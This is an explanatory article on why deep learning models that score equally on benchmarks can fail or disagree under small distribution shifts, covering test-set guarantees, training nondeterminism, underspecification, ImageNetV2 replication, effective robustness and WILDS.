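# Small distribution shifts and inconsistent training outcomes in deep learning

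## What a test score promises, and where the promise stops

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind most current systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and producing text. A deep learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the name of the animal in it. Engineers choose the function's general form, called the architecture, and a computer uses examples to set the millions or billions of numbers in it, called the weights. The engineers then test the finished model on a benchmark, a standard collection of examples with known answers, and publish the score.

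A model can do clearly worse on data that differ from the benchmark in ways a person would hardly notice. When the same engineers train the same model a second time, the new copy can also behave differently from the old one on such data, even though both got the same benchmark score. Both observations are consistent with the mathematics of testing, which does provide a guarantee, but a narrower one than people tend to read into a test score.

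### Training, testing and risk

Training starts from a set of examples, each an input paired with its correct answer, and a loss function, which assigns a number to each mistake. For classification, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, but the best choice of loss depends on who will use the model. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs a 2,000-kroner call-out. Deep networks are trained with a smooth substitute for the 0-or-1 loss. The computer starts with random weights, computes the loss on a small batch of examples, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this with the next batch, usually making many passes through the data.

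The quantity of interest is the model's risk, its expected loss on a stated distribution of data. If P stands for the source of the examples, f for the model and ℓ for the loss, then

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) coming from P.

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the expected error rate on examples drawn from P. We can't observe it directly, and the loss on the training examples is a poor estimate of it. Seldin illustrates this with the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each example the label of the most similar training example. The rule makes no errors on its own training data, because each training example is most similar to itself, but it usually makes many on new data.

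So developers hold some examples back, train on the rest, and score the model on the held-out set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. It works because the held-out examples had no influence on the weights. Replacing one of them with a fresh example from the same source would not change the model, so the average loss on the held-out set is an unbiased estimate of the risk. The argument requires the examples to be independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that the training examples, the test examples and the examples the model is later used on are all drawn independently from the same distribution.

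### The guarantee in numbers

Under those conditions every test example amounts to one toss of a biased coin, which lands on "wrong" with probability R_P(f). How far the error rate on n tosses can stray from the true bias is an old question in probability, and Wassily Hoeffding answered it in 1963 with an inequality that holds for any finite n. Writing R̂ for the error rate on the test set,

P(|R̂ − R_P(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

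Call the right-hand side δ, the chance of a misleading test that one is prepared to accept, and solve for the margin:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.69, and ε is √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.0136. A model that scores 90% on such a test therefore has a true accuracy between about 88.6% and 91.4%, unless the test set is one of the 5% of draws that fall outside this margin. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples, and a margin of one point either way takes about 18,400. *Generalization in Classification*, from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives roughly 15,000 for a one-point margin because it guards against error in one direction only. With the usual bell-curve approximation, 10,000 would be enough, which the textbook notes is the size of many popular test sets.

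The formula doesn't refer to the model. A network with a trillion weights gets the same margin of error as a rule of thumb, and nobody needs to understand how the network works. This is a large part of why testing has been so useful to the field, while theories about what networks learn have been less successful.

The guarantee requires that the developers fixed the model without consulting the test set, and Seldin warns that calling data a test set does not ensure this. If they fix twenty models beforehand and want the margin to hold for all of them, the chances of a misleading result add up, and the margin for 10,000 examples widens to about 1.8 points. If they look at the scores and then design the next model in response, the simple formula no longer applies, because the choice of model now depends on the test examples.

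### Which step fails under shift

Suppose the developers did everything properly, but the model is now used on data from another source, Q. The average loss on the test set is still close to its expected value, R_P(f). Only the last step of the argument fails, because it treats R_P(f) as the error rate users will see. They will see R_Q(f), and Hoeffding's inequality places no limit on the difference between the two.

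In an invented example, a speech recogniser gets 95% of recordings right when the speaker is an adult and 45% when the speaker is a child. On a test set with nine adults to every child, it scores 90%, and with 10,000 recordings that figure is accurate to within 1.4 percentage points. At a school where half the speakers are children, its accuracy is 70%. Testing it on ten million recordings in the original mixture would have made the 90% estimate more precise but would not have reduced the 20-point gap.

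*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the ordinary test as a guarantee only for new samples from exactly the training distribution. Theorists have bounds on error under shift, but these require some knowledge of how the new distribution is related to the training distribution. Using a model can also itself change the distribution. Seldin mentions a program that predicts congestion on a network link. Once operators reroute traffic based on its predictions, the predictions are wrong.

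### Kinds of shift, and what makes one small

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used or tested on. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, and shifted accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution. The standard classification groups shifts by which part of the relation between inputs x and answers y has changed.

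In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. A University of Pennsylvania lecture gives the example of driving in a new city, where the streets look different but what counts as a pedestrian hasn't changed. In label shift, the frequencies of the answers change, but each answer is still associated with the same kinds of input. The lecture's example is a flu outbreak, when more patients have flu but it causes the same symptoms as before. A model trained when flu was rare will diagnose it too rarely during the outbreak.

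The speech recogniser in the school is an example of subgroup shift, because the mix of adults and children changed but the way children speak did not. In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drink names, which vary by region in the United States, so the correct word for the same drink depends on where the customer is. These categories overlap in practice. A hospital in another country may have different scanners, older patients and different diagnostic criteria all at once.

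A shift counts as small here if, for a person, the task and what makes an answer correct stay the same. Examples include a new camera, a new test set collected under the old instructions, and new numbers in a word problem. The new numbers change the answer, but a pupil who could solve the old problem can solve the new one. Concept shift is excluded because it makes the old answers wrong, and no model could be blamed for giving them.

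A shift can be small in this sense and still be large mathematically. The automatic wildlife cameras in Miller and colleagues' study photograph the same species from different angles, in different light and against different backgrounds. A biologist barely notices the change, but it can alter nearly every pixel, and by a statistical measure, the two sets of pictures might barely overlap. The definition also requires some judgement. A new test set may contain more blurred or ambiguous pictures than the old one, in which case people would do worse on it too, and the only way to know is to test them.

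### What changes from one run to the next

A training recipe is everything that defines a training procedure except its random choices: the data, the architecture, and the method for adjusting the weights, with all its settings. Each run of the recipe produces one model. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list what can differ between two runs. The weights start from random values. The computer shuffles the training examples, so the batches differ. Many recipes also use augmentation, which randomly alters each example (by flipping or cropping a photograph, say), and some use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A single number, the random seed, normally fixes all of these choices.

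Rounding in the hardware can also make training runs differ. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the machine works from left to right and to 1 if it cancels the two large numbers first. Most training takes place on graphics processors (GPUs), which split each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and small delays in memory can change which partial result arrives first. The effect on a single operation is tiny (Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in one test), but it matters over a whole run. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that runs on an ordinary processor with every random choice held fixed produced identical predictions, while the weights of supposedly identical runs on a GPU diverged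 within 100 steps.

Developers can force a fixed order of operations, with a slowdown of around 15% in the software library that Summers and Dinneen tested. Whether this is enough depends on what one wants to repeat. *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a training run that outsiders can audit on commodity hardware, separates determinism (the same machine gives the same result each time) from bitwise reproducibility (different machines agree to the last digit). Most machine-learning software offers only determinism. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises the guidance for PyTorch, a widely used software framework, as saying that careful control of seeds makes training repeatable on one platform and release, but that there is no general guarantee across types of processor or versions of the software. This distinction matters in practice because models from two types of GPU can have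 similar accuracy but very different predictions, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024).

With a fixed seed, a developer can reproduce a model exactly. But the developer has no better reason to choose seed 1 than seed 2, and learns nothing about the model seed 2 would have produced by repeating the run with seed 1.

### Three senses of "converge"

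Practitioners say that training has converged, and the word covers three different claims. It can mean that the training loss has settled, so that further steps no longer reduce it. It can mean that the test score has settled, both within a run and from one run to another. Or it can mean that runs end in the same learned function, with the same answer to every input. (The weights themselves need not match for that, since one can renumber the internal units of a network without altering anything it computes.)

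For a linear model, the three senses of convergence mostly go together. Its loss surface is a single bowl, and with suitable settings training reaches the bottom from any starting point. A deep network's loss surface is not a single bowl, and an experiment by Summers and Dinneen shows that training can converge in one sense but not another. They trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and let every source of randomness vary. Accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation between runs of only 0.26 percentage points, so the runs had converged by test score. Yet two of the models gave different answers, on average, on 10.7% of the test images. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of images can disagree on at most 20%, and only if they are never wrong on the same image, so the observed disagreement is more than half the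 maximum.

These disagreements occur on data from the training distribution, where by construction they nearly cancel out in the score. They need not cancel on other data.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general condition in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A recipe is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well in-distribution but behave differently elsewhere. Two equations in three unknowns similarly have infinitely many solutions, and the one returned depends on the solver. A recipe that selects only for in-distribution performance cannot distinguish the model its makers wanted from the others that score equally well, even if that model is among the candidates.

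Their clearest example uses no neural network at all. Epidemiologists often describe an epidemic by the numbers of people who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered, in a population of size N. The infected group changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where β is the rate at which the disease passes on and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·I. Cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early counts determine that difference and nothing else about the two parameters.

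A growth rate of 0.1 a day fits both a disease with β = 0.2 and D = 10, since 0.2 − 1/10 = 0.1, and one with β = 1.1 and D = 1, since 1.1 − 1/1 = 0.1. Their curves are nearly identical for weeks. But the product βD, the number of people one patient infects at the outset, is 2 for the first disease and 1.1 for the second. In the full equations, the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD. In a city of a million people, about 153,000 would be ill at once at the peak of the first disease, compared with about 4,300 for the second.

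D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from these equations, so the form of the model was correct and only the parameters were unknown. They fitted β and D to the early counts by gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks. Fits that matched the observed data equally well produced peak forecasts that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting value of D. Holding back some of the early days as a test set would not have exposed the problem, because all of these fits would have passed. Epidemiologists deal with it by using information beyond the case counts, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

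Applying this to deep learning is partly an analogy. A network with more weights than training examples is bound to have many settings of those weights that fit the data, but only experiments can show whether the settings differ in ways that matter. D'Amour and colleagues then retrained image, language and medical models with different seeds, and found differences that the ordinary test had missed.

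### Failures that every run shares

Models can also fail under shift because the training data reward the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they already suspected. The ink was informative in the training pictures, perhaps more so than anything else in view, since the doctor may have known things about the patient that no photograph shows. A model that ignored it would have had a higher risk on that distribution. Better training makes the model rely more firmly on the ink, which will be missing when the classifier is used before a doctor has examined the patient. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and one would expect it in every run of the recipe.

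Retraining with new seeds helps to tell the two apart. If all the models lose ten points on the new data, the cause is something they share. If some lose two and others twenty, the training recipe did not determine the relevant behaviour, and it can produce at least one acceptable model. Both can happen together, in which case the average drops and the scores vary widely. The remedies also differ. Pictures without ink would help the skin classifier, whereas a developer with an underspecified recipe can also choose a good model from the runs, provided there is a stress test (an evaluation of a behaviour that in-distribution testing does not check) to identify it.

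Differences in behaviour between seeds prove that the training recipe did not determine that behaviour. But the data may not determine it even when all the seeds agree, because the architecture or training method may favour one of several solutions that fit equally well, and changing the seed does not remove that bias.

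## Rebuilt test sets and comparisons across many image models

The guarantee behind an ordinary test covers new examples from the same source. Researchers can check how well this guarantee holds in practice by collecting a second test set from that source under the original instructions and scoring existing models on it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. ImageNet contains larger photographs than CIFAR-10, in 1,000 classes.

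Researchers worried that the published scores might describe little more than how well the models suited particular test images. For years, developers had tried out designs on the same images and kept the designs that scored well, so the models were no longer independent of the test set.

### Collecting the pictures again

Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 2,000 pictures, CIFAR-10.1, from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. Each class contains pictures from several search keywords, so they matched the mix of keywords as well as the classes. Two graduate students on the team then labelled the pictures, following the same instructions as the paid students who had labelled the original.

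For ImageNet, the team repeated the original searches on the photo-sharing site Flickr. They kept only photographs uploaded in roughly the same years as the old ones, because cars and mobile phones look different now. Many search results have little to do with the search term, so the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to filter them. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the definition of one class and ticked those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture. The team then chose ten pictures per class and removed labeling errors by hand. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures.

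Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. When models were allowed five guesses per ImageNet picture, the best model of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%, close to the accuracy of the best competition entry of 2013.

### Why the ranking speaks against overfitting

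Recht and colleagues split the loss into three parts. Let R̂_old and R̂_new be a model's error rates on the two test sets, P the distribution behind the old set and Q the distribution behind the new one. Then

R̂_new − R̂_old = (R̂_new − R_Q) + (R_Q − R_P) + (R_P − R̂_old).

The first bracket is sampling error. Because nobody had tuned a model on the new pictures, the usual margin of error applies, which is about one percentage point for 10,000 pictures. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, which is any extra error from the new pictures being harder. The last is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which years of tuning have made the old error rate too low.

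The scores of a single model cannot separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, but the scores of many models can. If progress had come from tuning to the old pictures, the later models would owe more of their score to it than the early ones. Their gains on the old set would then shrink or vanish on the new one. Recht and colleagues found instead that the new accuracies followed a straight line, in percentage points:

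ImageNet: acc_new = 1.11 · acc_old − 20.2
CIFAR-10: acc_new = 1.69 · acc_old − 72.7

Each point of accuracy gained on the original ImageNet images corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.7 points. The ranking of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, ranked 64th on both versions of ImageNet.

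This rules out the most worrying kind of overfitting, but tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the slope unchanged. Checking for that would require a test set from the original collection that had been held back for years, and Recht and colleagues knew of none. They suggest that overfitting was limited partly because nearly all the models developers tried came from similar training methods on the same data, so the models differed less than their number suggests.

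### The difficulty of the new pictures

That leaves the distribution gap, and Recht and colleagues had a clue to its cause. They define an image's selection frequency as the share of workers who marked it as a member of its class. From the same pool of Flickr candidates, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test set with different selection frequencies. The 11-to-14-point drop comes from the version called MatchedFrequency, in which they tried to match the original test set's selection frequencies.

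| Version | How the team chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | To match the original, class by class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | At random from those with 0.7 or more | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points. The gap between the best and worst convolutional networks (the standard design for images at the time) from the years after AlexNet was about as large. A benchmark score therefore depends heavily on how strictly the test set's creators filtered the photographs.

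Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had gone wrong because ten workers give only a rough estimate of a picture's true selection frequency. They compare the problem to matching two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A always lands heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. If each coin is tossed ten times, about one in a thousand fair coins will also show ten heads. Those coins would seem to match pile A, even though they are fair.

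The original ImageNet pictures resemble pile A because they had already passed a strict filter, while the Flickr candidates resemble pile B because many of them are poor examples of their class. If eight workers out of ten tick a Flickr picture, there is a fair chance that it is a mediocre picture that scored well by chance. An ImageNet picture with the same score probably has a higher true frequency. Each picture's estimate is right on average, but matching on these estimates still fills the new set with pictures that are harder than the ones they were matched to.

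Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case. They assume that true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and that those in ImageNet follow Beta(α + 1, β). If n workers judge each picture, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the rebuilt set has the intended distribution, and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the unfiltered part is 4/14, or 29%. It falls to 9% with 40 workers, but no number of workers brings it to zero.

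Recht and colleagues had found average selection frequencies of 71% for the old set and 73% for the new one. When Engstrom and colleagues measured again with 40 workers per picture, they got 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. Both figures rose, probably because they screened their workers, but the order also reversed, as expected from the coin argument. The bias appears in the original data too. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

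Finally, they estimated how models would have scored on new pictures with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. The average drop shrank from 11.7 points (±1.0) to 3.6 (±1.5). The 3.6 figure depends on a statistical model of the true frequencies. Simply reweighting by the 40-worker figures left a drop of 5.7 points, and a standard correction for small samples left 4.6. By all three estimates, harder pictures account for at least half of the original drop. Some of the remainder may also be bias, for instance because the old pictures have now been approved by two groups of workers and the new ones by only one.

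The evidence is mixed on whether the shift was small in the sense that a person would do equally well on both sets. Workers agreed less about the new pictures, by almost five points. But when Recht and colleagues tested people on CIFAR-10, the new pictures that were hardest for models made little difference to average human accuracy, and later work found similar human accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. These findings are compatible, because a worker ticking boxes in a grid of 48 pictures may pass over one that a careful person would classify correctly. If that explains the difference, models lose accuracy on pictures that take people more attention but that people usually classify correctly.

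After the correction, the evidence against overfitting is weaker but still holds. The slope of the line for ImageNet becomes 1.01 (±0.09), so better models now lose about as much accuracy as worse ones, rather than less. If later progress had come from tuning to the old pictures, better models would lose more.

### Effective robustness

If models that do better on the old pictures also do better on the new ones, a high score on the new pictures says little about robustness. It may only reflect a better model. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. They first fit a curve β to ordinary models, which gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model's in-distribution accuracy. A model's effective robustness is whatever it achieves beyond that:

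ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_in(f)).

In an example from their discussion, model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, while model B scores 90% and 76%. The ImageNet line of Recht and colleagues can serve as β, though this means extrapolating slightly, since none of their models reached 90%. The line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% for model A, which therefore has an effective robustness of +6.4 points. For model B it predicts 79.7%, so its effective robustness is −3.7 points. Model B is still one point more accurate under this shift, which makes it the better choice for anyone who expects that shift. But the technique behind model A is worth copying, because combining it with a more accurate model might beat both.

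An intervention can also raise ρ while making the model worse, if it lowers in-distribution accuracy more than shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the model's shifted accuracy with the intervention minus its shifted accuracy without it. A useful intervention should make both measures positive.

### Which interventions helped

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Most conditions used ordinary test images that had been artificially altered, such as with noise, blur, simulated fog or adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes calculated to fool a model. Seven were natural, with unaltered photographs or video frames, and included ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied scenes.

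On ImageNetV2, the 78 models without special treatment lay almost exactly on one curve despite their different architectures. Most of the 86 models built for robustness lay on it too. Many of these had shown real gains on artificially altered images, but the gains hardly carried over to ImageNetV2. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruption and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial perturbations.

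Adversarial training, which means training a model on such perturbed images, did help in one natural setting. Taori and colleagues took short stretches of video and scored each model on whichever nearby frame it handled worst. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another. But their relative robustness was negative on both. On the first set, comparable models without adversarial training scored 8.5 points higher even on the worst frames.

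More training data was the only intervention that helped across several natural shifts, but the gains were modest. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. The largest improvement on ImageNetV2 came from a network trained on 300 million images, which reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same images did not improve (−0.23 points).

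Results differed somewhat for larger changes. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, combining two augmentation methods raised effective robustness by 11.2 points, and extra data raised it by up to 29.1. A person would recognise most of these objects too, but a painting differs more from a photograph than one Flickr photograph does from another. Training on heavily altered images may help a model handle a change of style without helping it handle slightly harder photographs.

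ImageNet-A, one of the natural test sets, can mislead because of how it was built. It contains only photographs that one particular network, a ResNet-50, got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among stronger models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Rapid progress on this kind of test mostly means that newer models make different mistakes from the model used to select the images.

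### WILDS and shifts from practice

Most uses of image models involve pictures very different from those on Flickr. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled ten datasets with specialists from the relevant fields. The datasets include 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, 455,954 tissue images from five hospitals, satellite pictures, online comments, product reviews and computer code.

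Every example in WILDS carries a label for its domain, meaning the camera, hospital, region or group of people it comes from. If P_d is the distribution of examples in domain d, the training data follow the mixture

P_train = Σ_d q_d · P_d,

where q_d is the share of domain d, and the test data follow another mixture with different shares. In some datasets, the test domains have a share of zero in training. The tumour detector, for example, has to work at a hospital it has never seen. Others involve subgroup shift, and for these Koh and colleagues usually report accuracy on the worst domain. The satellite task combines the two, with training images from earlier years and a separate score for each region of the world.

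On all ten datasets, models trained with standard methods performed substantially worse under shift than in-distribution, and existing methods for handling shift did not close the gap. For example, one model classified land use correctly in 55.3% of satellite images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

One of Koh and colleagues' criteria for including a dataset in WILDS was a large drop in performance under the shift. They report leaving out candidates where performance hardly changed, including object recognition for cars in different places and predicting the ratings of Yelp reviews by new users. WILDS is therefore a good place to test remedies, but its gaps are a poor basis for estimating how often a change of hospital or camera does harm, or the average risk of a shift.

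### How far the straight line extends

Miller and colleagues asked whether the regular pattern on rebuilt test sets also holds for shifts like those in WILDS. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large networks, and plotted shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy. They measured how well a line fit the points using R², which is 1 when all points lie on the line and 0 when the line predicts shifted accuracy no better than the average does.

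R² was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.997 for a further rebuild of CIFAR-10, and 0.984 for the WILDS satellite pictures. Changing a network's size or settings, stopping its training early, or giving it as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images moved it along the line but not off it. For these shifts, a developer who knows the line and a model's ordinary test score can closely predict its accuracy on the shifted data, though the gap between the two scores remains large.

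The fits are this close only on a transformed scale. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so an extra point means more at 95% than at 60%. Miller and colleagues therefore apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near its ends. Recht and colleagues had already given a simple account of why a line might appear on this scale. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty t, each model has a skill s, and the model gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − t). If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

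Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Making the pictures harder on average raises μ, which shifts every model by the same distance on the transformed scale. With σ² = 1 and a rise of 0.5 in μ, a model at 90% falls to about 82%, and one at 70% falls to about 57%. The better model loses 8 points and the weaker one 13, even though the better model has no special robustness. This effect may partly explain the slopes above 1 that Recht and colleagues found on the ordinary scale. They offered the account as an illustration and did not claim that real pictures have a single difficulty.

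Miller and colleagues proved a related result for an idealised problem with two classes, each a round cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. The shift moves the centres of the clouds in a random direction and changes their spread. The transformed accuracies of linear classifiers then lie close to a line, and the deviation shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. This happens because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the direction a given classifier relies on, so the shift favours no classifier over another. The proof requires that the direction of the shift be independent of the classifier and that the noise keep its shape.

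The exceptions fit this account fairly well. Adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images gave an R² of only 0.44, but noise with the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images gave 0.93. In the wildlife photographs, models that had first trained on ImageNet followed one line (R² of 0.88), while models trained from scratch followed a different line much less closely (0.54). ImageNet shows animals from many viewpoints, so models that trained on it first may have already learned something about new camera angles.

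Pretraining on other data did not always move models off the line. On the satellite pictures and the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets, pretrained models that were trained further on the task's own data scored higher on both tests but stayed on the line. Models trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training left the line and lost less accuracy under shift. They still lost some, which suggests that the rebuilt pictures are harder for networks. Two versions of CLIP, an early model that matches images with text descriptions, were slightly above the line.

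On the tumour images from WILDS, accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at the new hospital had no linear relationship. Among models with about 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained after averaging ten runs of each model, so random seeds do not fully explain it. Strong augmentation reduced the spread. This is the worst of the cases for a hospital choosing a model, because the ordinary test score would have been almost no help.

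### When better test scores go with worse results

In the tumour data, the relation disappears. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced cases where it reverses, with the most accurate models in-distribution being the least accurate under shift. They combined wrong labels in the training data with a misleading feature and trained the network to interpolation, meaning that it fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones.

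Sanyal and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a handwritten digit was less than five. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the answer, flipped some of the labels, and trained the network until it made no training errors. They then tested it on digits whose colour was less informative. In-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the shifted digits rose together when few labels were flipped, but one rose as the other fell when many were.

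They repeated this with more than 400 networks on satellite pictures, where the region of the world partly predicted the correct label. The relation was negative when the label-noise rate was one half and the networks fit the training data perfectly. Without noise, it was positive. With noise but without a perfect fit, for instance when training was stopped early, it was still positive but weaker. The negative relation also required the misleading feature.

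A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows how this can happen. To reproduce a wrong label, a classifier has to give weight to irrelevant details of that example, because the relevant features point to the right answer. Suppose that the relevant features contribute +1 in favour of the right answer, and that the classifier has also put a weight of 0.01 on each of 1,000 irrelevant features. On familiar data, the irrelevant features vary around zero and their contributions mostly cancel. If a shift moves each of them by 0.2 in the unfavourable direction, they contribute 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2 against the right answer, and the classifier gets it wrong. With only 100 such features, the total would be 0.2 and the classifier would still be right.

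More data does not necessarily help, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, larger noisy datasets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy under the shift. The argument assumes that the shift pushes the irrelevant features in a harmful direction, and few developers would knowingly train on labels with that much noise. The experiments show that the reversal can happen with ordinary networks, but not how often it does.

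### Benchmarks without misleading features

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) summarises Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo's proposed explanation for why so many benchmarks show a clean upward line. Their example resembles the surgical ink in the skin-cancer pictures. A model learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays by detecting chest tubes, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis.

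A benchmark can reveal that a model relies on tubes only if tubes stop being informative in the test data. If the test X-rays come from another hospital where treated patients also have tubes, the model will do well on both sets. Models that make better use of every clue in the training data will then also do better under shift, so their scores on the two sets fall along a line. Salaudeen and Koyejo call such a benchmark misspecified, and they conclude that many of the image datasets in WILDS and in DomainBed, another popular collection, are misspecified.

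The label fits if the aim is to test whether a model ignores misleading features. It fits less well if the aim is to predict how a wildlife classifier will do on the next camera, where the old clues may well still be useful. The disagreement is about which shifts to expect, and a clean linear trend in accuracy on one test set doesn't guarantee good performance under other shifts.

Their argument also bears on a well-known negative result. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for methods that learn from several domains in order to work on an unseen one. Across seven datasets, ordinary training, done carefully, matched or beat the specialised methods. The paper also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because a developer who has no data from the new domain can't tune on it. A later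 benchmark study, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation. But if the clues in DomainBed's training data stay useful in its test data, ordinary training had an advantage because it uses all of them. The result would then be weaker evidence about how the methods compare when a clue, such as a chest tube, stops being useful.

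### Disagreement about the best remedy

Some benchmarks contain misleading features on purpose. Waterbirds consists of images of water birds and land birds on backgrounds that usually match the bird, and the score is the accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, such as water birds on land. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 training methods on several such benchmarks. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and the two sets of scores were negatively correlated across all methods.

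Bell and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to a difference in what makes each benchmark hard. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the misleading feature. They then compare how well the two predict the correct labels in the worst group:

K = log [P(labels | reweighted model) / P(labels | ordinary model)].

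A high K means that discouraging the model from using the feature helps a lot, so the feature must have been a large part of the difficulty. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, has 2.39. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so the reweighted model did worse. Its worst groups are hard for some other reason, and one would not expect correcting for misleading backgrounds to help. As a check, Bell and colleagues built a copy of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds, and its K was also 1.32.

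Other benchmarks failed more basic tests. On one with altered ImageNet backgrounds, ordinary training did about equally well on every group, so there was nothing for a remedy to fix. Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute K for their own data and rely on the benchmark with the most similar value, instead of averaging over all of them. This only works if someone has already noticed and labelled the misleading feature.

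### More recent models and generated images

The ImageNetV2 scores above come from models from 2012 to 2020, so the sizes of those drops are not estimates for the vision-language models now in use. More recent work has also moved away from fixed sets of photographs. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add weather or a change of style to pictures of ImageNet classes, with 14 kinds of change at five strengths. This lets a developer see how much snow it takes before a model stops recognising a car.

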